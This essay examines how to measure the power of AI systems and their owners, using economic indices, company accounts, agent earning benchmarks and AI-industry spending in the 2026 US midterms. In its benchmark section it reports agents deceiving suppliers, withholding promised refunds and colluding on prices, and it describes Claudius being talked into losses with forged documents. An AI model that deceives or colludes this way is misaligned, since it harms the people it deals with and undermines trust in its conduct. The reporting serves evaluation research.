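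A healthy system can sometimes correct an unhealthy one, as when a state regulates a market, but harm can also spread through the same connections. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Correcting one problem can also create another elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

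In a hypothetical model of how the losses could build up, people begin with 100 points of influence in each of the three systems and lose 2 points a year in each. Every point lost in one system also causes a loss of a quarter of a point in each of the others the following year. The annual loss in each system rises from 2 points to 3, then to 3.5, and levels off near 4. After ten years, people have lost about 36 points in each system, compared with 20 if the systems did not affect one another.

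The model also raises a problem for using this argument to support several measures. All three scores fall together, so any one of them would be a perfect proxy for the others. Mutual reinforcement alone therefore favors a single measure. Separate measures are worth the extra effort if one system changes before the others, or if someone wants to know where to intervene.

Kulveit and colleagues allow that the three could change at different rates. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture changes first. People use values they get from culture to govern the state, and the state regulates the economy. Bad regulation then speeds up the adoption of AI, which changes culture further. If so, economic figures would be among the last to change. The evidence for this is thin, however. *Memetic Capture* claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions,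 but it cites a source from 2014, which is too early to cover much of that change.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each system:

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; AI spending without human supervision; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
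| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people or AI mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture spreads; tests of AI's ability to move people emotionally, write persuasively and create ideologies; monitoring of AI's influence on its users |
| State | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and security forces; how well traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes |

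They also want researchers to look for feedback between the systems, for instance by tracking AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, where one kind of power is used to gain another.

Several of these would improve on ordinary accounts, especially the figure for unsupervised spending. The other indicators need more work. Laws were growing longer and harder to read well before anyone used AI to draft them, so attributing their complexity to AI requires a baseline. AI could write most of the product descriptions people read without changing their beliefs. Calculating AI's share of GDP requires deciding how much of a lawyer's fee to credit to the program that drafted the contract. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no outside reference point for checking how well many of these systems serve people.

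Evidence from individual conversations might help with the cultural indicators. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real chatbot use, which it distinguishes from the more permanent and structural kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It also suggests that the first kind could lead to the second if teams of people and AI produce work that departs systematically from the values of teams without AI, yet win the market because they are more efficient. A researcher could look for this by giving both kinds of team the same brief and comparing the results.

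### The problem of weights

A composite index combines several scores, so somebody has to decide how much each should count. The main objection to such an index is that this choice is arbitrary and can determine the result.

Three hypothetical AI systems each have three scores out of 100. A city manager buys supplies, processes permits and answers residents' questions. A news assistant summarises current events, and a companion chatbot talks to lonely people for hours a day. The money-weighted sum gives 60% of the weight to the economic score and 20% to each of the other two. The opinion-weighted sum gives 60% to the social score. The last column uses the opinion weights but multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

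| System | Economic | Political | Social | Money-weighted sum | Opinion-weighted sum | Opinion-weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City manager | 50 | 40 | 35 | 45 (1st) | 39 (3rd) | 39 (1st) |
| News assistant | 20 | 10 | 65 | 27 (2nd) | 45 (2nd) | 35 (2nd) |
| Companion | 5 | 5 | 90 | 22 (3rd) | 56 (1st) | 28 (3rd) |

Changing the weights reverses the ranking, and multiplication reverses it again, although the systems stay the same. Equal weights, which sound neutral, give a different order, with the city manager scoring 42, the companion 33 and the news assistant 32.

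The product in the last column is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight before multiplying. For the city manager, the calculation is 50^0.2 × 40^0.2 × 35^0.6 ≈ 39. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses this kind of average to rate the capability of autonomous AI systems, partly because it gives lower totals to systems with uneven scores. A zero on any scale makes the total zero. That may be reasonable for capability, since a system that can't act at all gains little from planning well. It is a poor fit for influence, because if the companion's political score fell from 5 to zero, its total would also be zero, even if it was shaping the opinions of millions of people.

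Adding the scores for different forms of power implies that a system can make up for a lack of political power with enough social power, at a constant rate, while multiplying them implies that it needs some of each. Which is closer to the truth depends on how easily holders can turn one form of power into another, and that varies between countries. In 2010, the United Nations switched from adding the health, education and income scores in its Human Development Index to multiplying them, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor schools.

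The choice of headings affects the total even when every heading has equal weight. Influence over belief would count for a quarter of the total in Mann's scheme but two-fifths in that of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, because they split it into two headings. Mann might object to any total. Who Rules America, a website on the study of power, quotes his statement that the four sources of power are overlapping networks, "not dimensions, levels, or factors of a single social totality". If he is right, adding the four scores would not measure any single quantity.

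Changing the weights doesn't always change the result. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) compares the legal powers that governments have over misinformation, with a weight of 1 for the power to order a correction, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. Giving every power the same weight didn't change the regional pattern. The African and Asia-Pacific groups still had the highest averages, and the group of Western European and other states still had the lowest. This check is useful, but regional averages can stay in order while individual countries change places, and the paper warns against reading the index as a precise ranking. If one AI system outscores another under every heading, it will rank higher with any positive weights, whether the scores are added or multiplied. None of the three invented systems outscores another under every heading, so their order is easy to reverse.

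An expert panel could agree on weights, but agreement wouldn't make them correct, and companies would have an interest in the outcome. A better reply is to publish the separate scores without a total. Kim and colleagues leave room for this. They accept that the dimensions may not be comparable, and they plan to publish a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each relation and a written account of what the numbers leave out.

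A regulator with enough staff to examine only one system would still have to choose. The purpose of the examination can often decide which one, since an election authority has good reason to start with the companion and a procurement office with the city manager. A regulator could also examine every system that scores above 60 under any heading, which would include the companion and the news assistant but not the city manager. Setting the threshold also takes judgement, but people can debate it one heading at a time, without deciding how many votes are worth a million dollars. Separate scores also make some changes easier to see. If the companion's political score rose from 5 to 25, its money-weighted total would rise only from 22 to 26, and it would still rank last.

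## How well economic figures predict power

If one figure reliably predicted who gets their way, nobody would need to argue about weights. Political scientists have tested several such figures on countries, because records cover two centuries of wars and armed disputes, many of which had a clear winner. AI systems have no comparable record. The nearest substitutes are company accounts and a few tests in which AI agents try to earn money.

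### Beckley's test on states

To test his argument for subtracting costs, Beckley compared three ways of predicting the winner. The first picks the side with the larger GDP. The second picks the side with the higher score on the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's share of six world totals. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* lists these as military expenditure, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. The third picks the side with the higher GDP multiplied by GDP per person, a stand-in for net resources.

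| Measure | Winners picked in 54 two-sided wars | Winners picked in 276 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 78% | 70% |

GDP alone picks the winner about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) combines six indicators, two of them military, but predicts winners barely better than GDP. Adding indicators helps little if most of them share a fault, and most of CINC's indicators rise with a country's size, whether or not that size is useful.

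Beckley's explanation is that a large population produces a lot but also consumes a lot. He divides the costs into production (the inputs an economy uses up and the damage it does), welfare (feeding, schooling and caring for people) and security (policing a country and guarding its borders). Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, one with a billion people and the other with 50 million, and keeping a person alive costs $800 a year. The first country spends $800 billion on upkeep and has $200 billion left for ships or allies. The second spends $40 billion and has $960 billion left. China lost the First Opium War to Britain even though its economy was several times the size of Britain's when the war began in 1839.

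Multiplying by GDP per person is a crude way to make this correction. In the example, the second country's GDP per person is 20 times the first's, so the formula gives it 20 times the power, although it has only 4.8 times as much left to spend. Beckley used the formula because nobody has full accounts of upkeep for the nineteenth century. It works for ranking two sides, which is all his test requires, but it would be a poor guide to how much more powerful one side is than the other.

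The improvement also comes from few cases, since ten percentage points of 54 wars is about five wars. The formula and GDP usually predict the same winner, so only the wars where they disagree can show which is better. If they disagreed on 15, the formula must have been right in about 10 and GDP in about 5, and coin flips would do at least that well 15% of the time. The disputes are stronger evidence because the formula correctly predicted about 17 more of them than GDP did. However, the same rivals often have repeated disputes, so these 276 disputes provide less information than 276 unrelated ones would.

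Beckley acknowledges that no measure of resources could predict every winner. Luck decides some wars, and so does resolve, as in Vietnam. A subtler problem is selection, because weak states often give way without fighting, and a list of wars omits those cases. Suppose the weaker side gives in at once in 60 of 100 quarrels, and the stronger side wins 28 of the 40 that become wars. The stronger side has then won 70% of the wars but prevailed in 88% of the quarrels. A study of AI companies that counted only lawsuits and open political fights would have the same fault, because it would omit every rule that a government dropped before a fight began.

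### Rival measures of national power

Other researchers have moved away from general economic figures. Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, argues that the usual measures look wrong on their face because they concentrate on latent power, meaning resources a country could turn into force. They include major weapons only indirectly. His own measure covers 1865 to 2019 and counts naval, air, land and nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. It would rank a rich, lightly armed country below a poorer one with a large arsenal, which makes sense for a war next month but much less for one in ten years. The equivalent for AI would be to measure what a system can already do to people's beliefs or to a government's computers, rather than the money that might pay for such abilities later. But a count of warships does not measure a country's influence over trade, and a test of an AI system's hacking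 ability would be just as narrow.

Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz (2020) kept Beckley's idea but directly subtracted the cost of the population's basic subsistence from GDP. They call the result surplus domestic product. For the two countries above, this method gives the ratio of 4.8.

In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that the standard ratio of two countries' CINC scores was barely better than random guessing at predicting how disputes end. This is a harsher result for CINC than Beckley's 64%, but the two are compatible because Carroll and Kenkel counted stalemate as a possible ending, and a measure can pick winners fairly well without predicting whether anyone will win. They then trained machine-learning models on the same six indicators, and the resulting score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the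 ratio did, because it used information in the indicators that a simple average discards.

Their method also answers the objection that weights in an index are arbitrary. If researchers have a long list of outcomes, they can choose the combination of indicators that best predicts them and test it on cases they held back. For AI systems, they would need hundreds of recorded conflicts between systems, or between systems and people, with a known winner in each. Until someone collects such a list, researchers can't use this method to test whether an index with expert-chosen weights, or a bank balance, predicts the winner.

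### What an AI company has left

Beckley's subtraction can be tried on Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts to sell shares. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes that quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented short-term, which costs significantly more than long-term capacity, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts the total cost of computing at about $10 billion. Staff cost $1.71 billion, an estimated $1.1 billion of it in stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

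| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | about −10 |
| Staff, including stock | −1.71 |
| Donation matching | −2.0 |
| Everything else | about −3.8 |
| Operating result | −0.57 |
| Operating result without stock pay and donation matching | about +2.5 |

The last line is the closest to Beckley's net resources, because stock and the donation charge used no cash in the quarter. That line equals the 15% adjusted margin that Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In the second quarter, the margin was 19% on revenue of $11.6 billion, which left $2.2 billion. So revenue grew 47% in three months, while the money left over grew about 16%.

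The result depends heavily on what counts as upkeep. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of the year. The company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least an estimated $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. If research is optional, Anthropic could have stopped it and had about $5.2 billion to spend, nearly a third of its revenue, instead of an operating loss of $0.69 billion. But customers would drift to competitors with newer models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as an admission that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Research might be optional for a single election season, but over five years it is as much a part of upkeep as food is for a country.

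Free access to Claude also counts as a cost that lowers net resources, but it may create influence by reaching people who don't pay for the chatbot. Tom's Hardware estimates that this access took up to $640 million of computing in the same six months. Governments have similar costs, such as foreign broadcasting.

Investors' money affects the result far more than any of these adjustments. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The November share sale raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The total is $226 billion before the autumn's spending. At the third quarter's rate, the company's operations would take over 22 years to produce that much. By this measure, Anthropic's power comes mainly from what investors expect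 it to earn.

Net profit does not show this wealth. As Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, the net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 included a $72.4 billion charge on notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. An analyst who used net profit as a proxy for power would have concluded that Anthropic was failing when investors had decided it was worth far more.

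However, much of the $226 billion isn't free to spend. Rijo reports purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Subtracting all of it would give minus $669 billion, which isn't a sensible measure of power because the contracts deliver computers that should bring in revenue over many years. Some contracts can also be cancelled, such as a deal with SpaceX that runs to 2029 but that Anthropic can leave from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. But Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, while revenue at the third quarter's pace is about $68 billion a year, so Anthropic will spend its reserves on chips unless sales keep rising.

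Some AI companies' investors are also their suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, and that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Adding up the economic power of the whole industry could therefore count the same dollars twice, as Anthropic's funds and as Amazon's sales. The arrangement also gives Amazon some power over Anthropic that can't be seen from Anthropic's balance.

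Beckley's lesson may not apply to companies as strongly as to states. A major war can take a large part of what a country produces, so upkeep limits how hard it can fight. Political campaigns cost far less than data centres. A $100 million campaign would take 4% of the $2.5 billion left over from Anthropic's operations in one quarter, and a company with a tenth as much left over could afford the same campaign. Once a company can pay for every useful advertisement and lobbyist, additional billions may add little to its influence. Net resources should therefore be a much better guide to which companies can compete politically than to how those companies rank in influence.

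### Tests of AI systems as earners

None of this money belongs to Claude, and it is hard to tell from a company's accounts what a system could earn if somebody gave it a budget. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the AI company Inflection, proposed testing this by instructing a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. He suggested this as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The system would have to find a product people wanted, get it designed and manufactured, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Suleyman expected a system to manage this with minor human help within about a year, and with none within three to five years.

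The test rewards action in the world rather than conversation alone, but a single success could be luck. A system that staked the whole $100,000 on a fair bet paying ten times the stake would pass 10% of the time. A tester would therefore need to run many attempts and count the failures. The tester would also have to examine how the money was made, since fraud can also multiply $100,000.

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a smaller and repeatable version called Vending-Bench in February 2025. An agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the money, and its score is its cash plus the value of unsold goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while the one human who tried it ended with $844. But the model's worst run lost money,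 ending at $476. In another run it treated the business as closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Every model had some runs that collapsed in this way.

Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478 at its launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The researchers had told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, and Opus 4.6 promised refunds that it never sent and lied to suppliers. In a version with competing machines, it also got its rivals to agree to keep prices up. Some of its earnings therefore came from influencing others through deception, although the suppliers, customers and rivals were all software.

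Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with real customers in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius, with humans doing the physical work. Claudius turned down an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked metal cubes and sold them at a loss. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

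The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and gave Claudius better tools for tracking customers and stock. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having unprofitable weeks. Employees could still manipulate Claudius. After a vote on what to call a new AI manager, one employee persuaded it that a human colleague had been elected chief executive. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a similar machine in their newsroom, used forged board documents and patient argument to get its prices cut to zero, and it ended up losing more than $1,000.

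These losses reflect the customers' power over Claudius, in Dahl's terms, whereas Suleyman had in mind the system's influence on others. A shopkeeping score partly measures how well a system resists pressure, which also matters outside shops. A system that a stranger can talk into giving away a games console would be dangerous as an adviser to a minister, however much it could earn in a simulation.

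The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on paid work instead of trade. It consists of 240 projects that human freelancers had completed for a total of over $140,000, including architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human graders compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

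The best agent in 2025, Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Few economic statistics, if any, rise sixteenfold in 13 months, so the index is useful as a warning of what AI could soon sell.

The score still doesn't measure income. The agents don't find clients, negotiate fees or receive payment. Each project also counts equally, although fees differ widely. An agent that succeeded at only the cheaper half of the projects would score 50%, but because the median fee was $200, the fees for those 120 projects would total at most $24,000, about 17% of the fees for all projects. And as more agents learn to do the same work, its price should fall, so each system's earnings could fall even as its score rises.

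### From earnings to other kinds of influence

Earning money and influencing people draw on some of the same skills. Running a business for a simulated year and running a political campaign both require planning, remembering promises and judging what other people want. A high score on Vending-Bench 2 or the Remote Labor Index is therefore some evidence that a system could carry out a long political task if someone gave it one.

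Success on these tests is weak evidence that a system would change anyone's mind. A client who orders an animation already wants it and could hire a human to make it. If the agent's work is just as good, the client ends up with nearly the same film, so M for the film's content is close to zero. An agent could score 100% on the Remote Labor Index this way, and it would then have a large effect on freelancers' incomes but very little on what clients believed or how they voted. A companion chatbot that couldn't design a kitchen, however, might change its users' opinions every day. The tests are an even weaker measure of political influence, because running a shop or completing a freelance project gives a system no official authority.

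A researcher could test whether earnings predict persuasiveness by giving the same models an earnings test and a persuasion test. The scores would probably rise together because newer models tend to be better at most things, so a correlation alone would prove little. A more useful test would compare models of similar general ability. If those that earned more also persuaded more, earnings would add information that an ordinary capability test lacks. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues could be a starting point, because its five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. If the same five earned widely different amounts as shopkeepers, an earnings score would be a bad guide to at least this kind of persuasion.

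Even a strong correlation between skills would leave open whether the money itself matters. To test that, researchers could give copies of the same model different budgets at random. Suppose 200 simulated towns each vote on a bypass, and in each town two copies argue for opposite sides, one with $1,000 to spend and the other with $10,000. If the richer copy won in 100 towns, money would have made no difference, and if it won in 156, its success rate would match the 78% in Beckley's wars. The researchers could then lower initial support for the richer copy's side from 50% to 30% and see how soon its advantage disappeared. Simulated voters may be easier or harder to move than real ones, so researchers would need to repeat a good result with people, on a question with stakes low enough for the experiment to be ethical.

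## Whether money buys elections and laws

The American midterms of November 2026 left detailed records of what people in the AI industry spent and what they got for it, although no one assigned campaign budgets at random, as an experiment would require. Midterms come halfway through a president's term, when voters fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Investors, executives and staff of AI companies paid for advertising on both sides of a fight over regulation. No AI system had its own campaign budget, so the results are evidence about whether the owners of AI systems can turn wealth into political power.

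Political money can buy votes on election day, access to officials, silence from legislators who fear it will be spent against them next, and changes to the wording of a law. A donor whose candidates all lose may still get a favourable clause, so election results show only part of the money's influence.

### Who paid

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but nonprofits linked to them usually don't have to name their donors.

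Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants one federal framework for AI in place of stricter state laws. Its backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Two former members of Congress founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First has ties to Anthropic and defends state AI laws, although one founder, Brad Carson, told CNBC that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably replace them (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026).

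Published totals for the two networks differ because they count different things. HR NEWS (2026) notes that Leading the Future announced raising $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's filing for that period showed $50.3 million. Leading the Future (2026) then reported another $25.2 million for January to March, bringing the sum to $75.5 million. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) puts the committee's receipts up to 14 October at $75.98 million, so almost nothing came in after March. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network had announced a total of more than $140 million. The gap between that figure and the committee's receipts may be pledges, or gifts to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors.

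Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally based on FEC records, puts the total raised by the super PAC network at $80.8 million. That figure appears to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to the main committee and again when the committee passed it to Think Big, its Democratic arm. Without the transfer, the total is about $76 million, and four people gave $75 million of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million together.

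Public First's money is harder to trace. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and announced another $20 million in July, on condition that the group not use either gift to influence elections. Scripps News attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic, but the company's disclosed share was a quarter, because the second gift came after the group announced that total. The condition restricts the group less than it seems to, because a nonprofit with $20 million set aside for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

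Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which also uses FEC data, shows that Public First's Democratic arm had raised $20.7 million by the end of September. About $15.4 million of that came from the nonprofit, so voters can't find out who originally gave three-quarters of the money. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.15 million that some people at Anthropic gave under their own names, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

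### The primaries and Alex Bores

Both networks concentrated on primaries, in which voters choose each party's candidate. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million for the two networks together, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First.

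Much of the advertising barely mentioned AI. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and referred only to promoting American technology investment. Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups also rarely referred to their industries in the Illinois primaries. A candidate who wins this way has no mandate from voters on AI but knows who paid for the advertisements.

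The largest sums went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had helped write the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and Leading the Future made him its first target. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) records $8.16 million spent against him. For spending in his support, Citation Needed counts $13.2 million from Public First and Transformer counts $15.0 million. Both trackers rely on FEC records. The race ended in June, so later advertising can't explain the difference, but Transformer's count is more recent and has had more time to include late or corrected reports. Fortune (2026) gives $19 million, but that figure covers pro-safety super PACs generally and could include groups outside Public First.

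Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35%, against 39.1% for Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future had targeted Bores, but its effect on the result is hard to isolate because Lasher also had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had spent $10 million supporting him.

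The attack may not have hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him close to winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* describes two polls from earlier in the campaign, when the networks had spent $2.55 million. Bores led in Public First's poll but not in Leading the Future's.

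To settle this with Dahl's measure, M, someone would have to know Bores's chance of losing both with and without the attack. If he had a 20% chance of winning without the attack and a 10% chance with it, the attack's M for his defeat was 0.10. If the attack attracted publicity and most of the $15 million on his side, his chance of winning may have risen from 5% to 40%, making M minus 0.35. Bores would probably lose in either case, so his defeat doesn't settle which is right. The effect of the money spent on his behalf is equally hard to assess, since Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one and still lost, though perhaps by much less than it would have otherwise.

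Money can also fail to buy the winner's loyalty. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you."

### The general election

The networks cut back their spending after June. Sledge found that, just before the general election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent $37.3 million across 50 races by Citation Needed's final count, so it spent about $10 million after the primaries.

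More than half of that went to support one candidate, Darline Graham, a Republican senator. President Trump had picked her to defend a seat in South Carolina, which he had carried by 18 points in 2024. As her lead disappeared, American Mission, the network's Republican arm, and a new committee called Building the Future began advertising for her. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) put the total at $4.8 million just after the vote, and later filings raise it to $5.2 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) traces $2.51 million of it to Building the Future, which spent on no other race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat.

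Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, the owner of the AI company xAI, spent far more. The Straits Times' *US midterms* put his total at over $445 million, based on filings available at the election. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) uses filings from December, which add $41 million from the last days of the campaign. At least $215 million of it supported Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who received just under 43% of the vote. Musk backed 40 candidates with at least $100,000 each, and two of them won.

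The cryptocurrency industry spent $166 million, including $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, who won. Its super PAC Fairshake spent $11.9 million supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was re-elected easily.

| Spender | Amount | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $8.2 million | Defeat Bores in a House primary | Bores lost |
| Public First | $15.0 million | Elect Bores | Bores lost |
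| Leading the Future | $5.2 million | Elect Graham | Graham lost |
| Musk | At least $215 million | Elect Paxton | Paxton lost |
| Crypto industry | $64 million | Defeat Brown | Brown won |
| Crypto industry | $11.9 million | Re-elect Ricketts | Ricketts won |

### Why win rates mislead

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two hadn't yet faced voters, a success rate of 96% in the decided races. Musk's success rate was 5%. These rates are hard to accept as measures of what money achieves, because they would imply that AI money almost always works and Musk's almost never does, even though he spent 13 times as much as the whole network did on its races.

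The high rate is easily explained by donors' preference for candidates who are likely to win. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) names two of the network's choices, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, who were already frontrunners with the president's endorsement. Public First's Republican arm also backed Hern, with about $808,000, so both networks could count him as a success although they wanted different laws. They were behaving like Dahl's chameleon, the senator who looks powerful because he always joins the majority. Backing a likely winner can still be sensible for a donor who wants access to the future senator.

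Musk's low rate has a different cause. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats, helped by anger about prices and the war with Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Suppose Graham would have lost by eight points without the AI industry's help, and the advertisements reduced that to five. Three points is a large effect for $5.2 million and would have decided a close race, but she would still have lost. Her defeat is equally consistent with the advertisements doing nothing, or helping Andrews by giving her an unpopular industry to run against. Talarico, Paxton's opponent, used Musk's spending this way.

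Ohio offers a slightly better comparison because the crypto industry opposed the same candidate twice. Crypto groups spent about $40 million against Brown in 2024, when he lost by less than four points, and $64 million in 2026, when he won. The national mood mattered more than the extra $24 million, but Brown also had a different opponent, and 2024 was a presidential year.

In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt studied House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so that their personal qualities stayed roughly constant while their spending changed. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's share of the vote by less than a third of a percentage point, much less than a simple comparison of rich and poor campaigns suggests. The method can't control for everything, since a candidate may raise more the second time because the race has become closer.

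Random assignment can show whether campaign spending changes voters' minds. In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let Alan Gerber and three other political scientists randomly assign where and when to run about $2 million of its early advertising. At the heaviest volume, television advertisements raised support for Perry by roughly five points, but the gain had mostly vanished a week later. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average persuasive effect of zero in general elections. They found effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label.

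That pattern fits the networks' preference for primaries, and it also fits a vote in California. Proposition 40, a ballot measure, would have put a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Opponents outspent supporters by 250 to 1, and on election night the measure appeared headed for defeat in a heavily Democratic state. Russell expected the rich to win when a question is complicated and opinion is divided, and a wealth tax with disputed side effects is such a question. But as with the candidates, nobody knows how Californians would have voted if both sides had spent the same.

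An AI network could run an experiment to measure how its own spending affects votes. It could list 40 primaries in which it has a preferred candidate, pair those with similar polls and endorsements, and toss a coin to choose which candidate in each pair gets $500,000. This would cost $10 million, about a quarter of what Leading the Future spent. The network should compare vote shares, since 20 pairs would produce too few changed winners to reveal an effect. If the vote shares within a pair typically differ by ten points for other reasons, the experiment could detect an effect of about five points but would probably miss a two-point effect. The result should include the effect of any money that rivals spend in response, because a real campaign would provoke that spending too. Donors seem unlikely to agree, since half of their preferred candidates would get no help.

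### Why the industry spends so little

The AI industry's political spending is small compared with what it could gain from friendlier laws. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traces $207 million from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients in this election cycle. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). If friendlier laws raised the two companies' combined value by 1%, their owners would gain about $20 billion, almost a hundred times the industry's political spending. If that spending reliably bought such laws, we would expect the industry to spend more.

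In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why so little money is spent on politics when government decisions are worth so much. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took up the question in "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003). Candidates, parties and groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, while the federal government spent about $2 trillion a year. Defence firms gave $10.6 million and received contracts worth about $134 billion. If donations bought contracts at that rate, about a hundredth of a cent per dollar of contracts, a firm would do well to borrow as much as it could and donate it.

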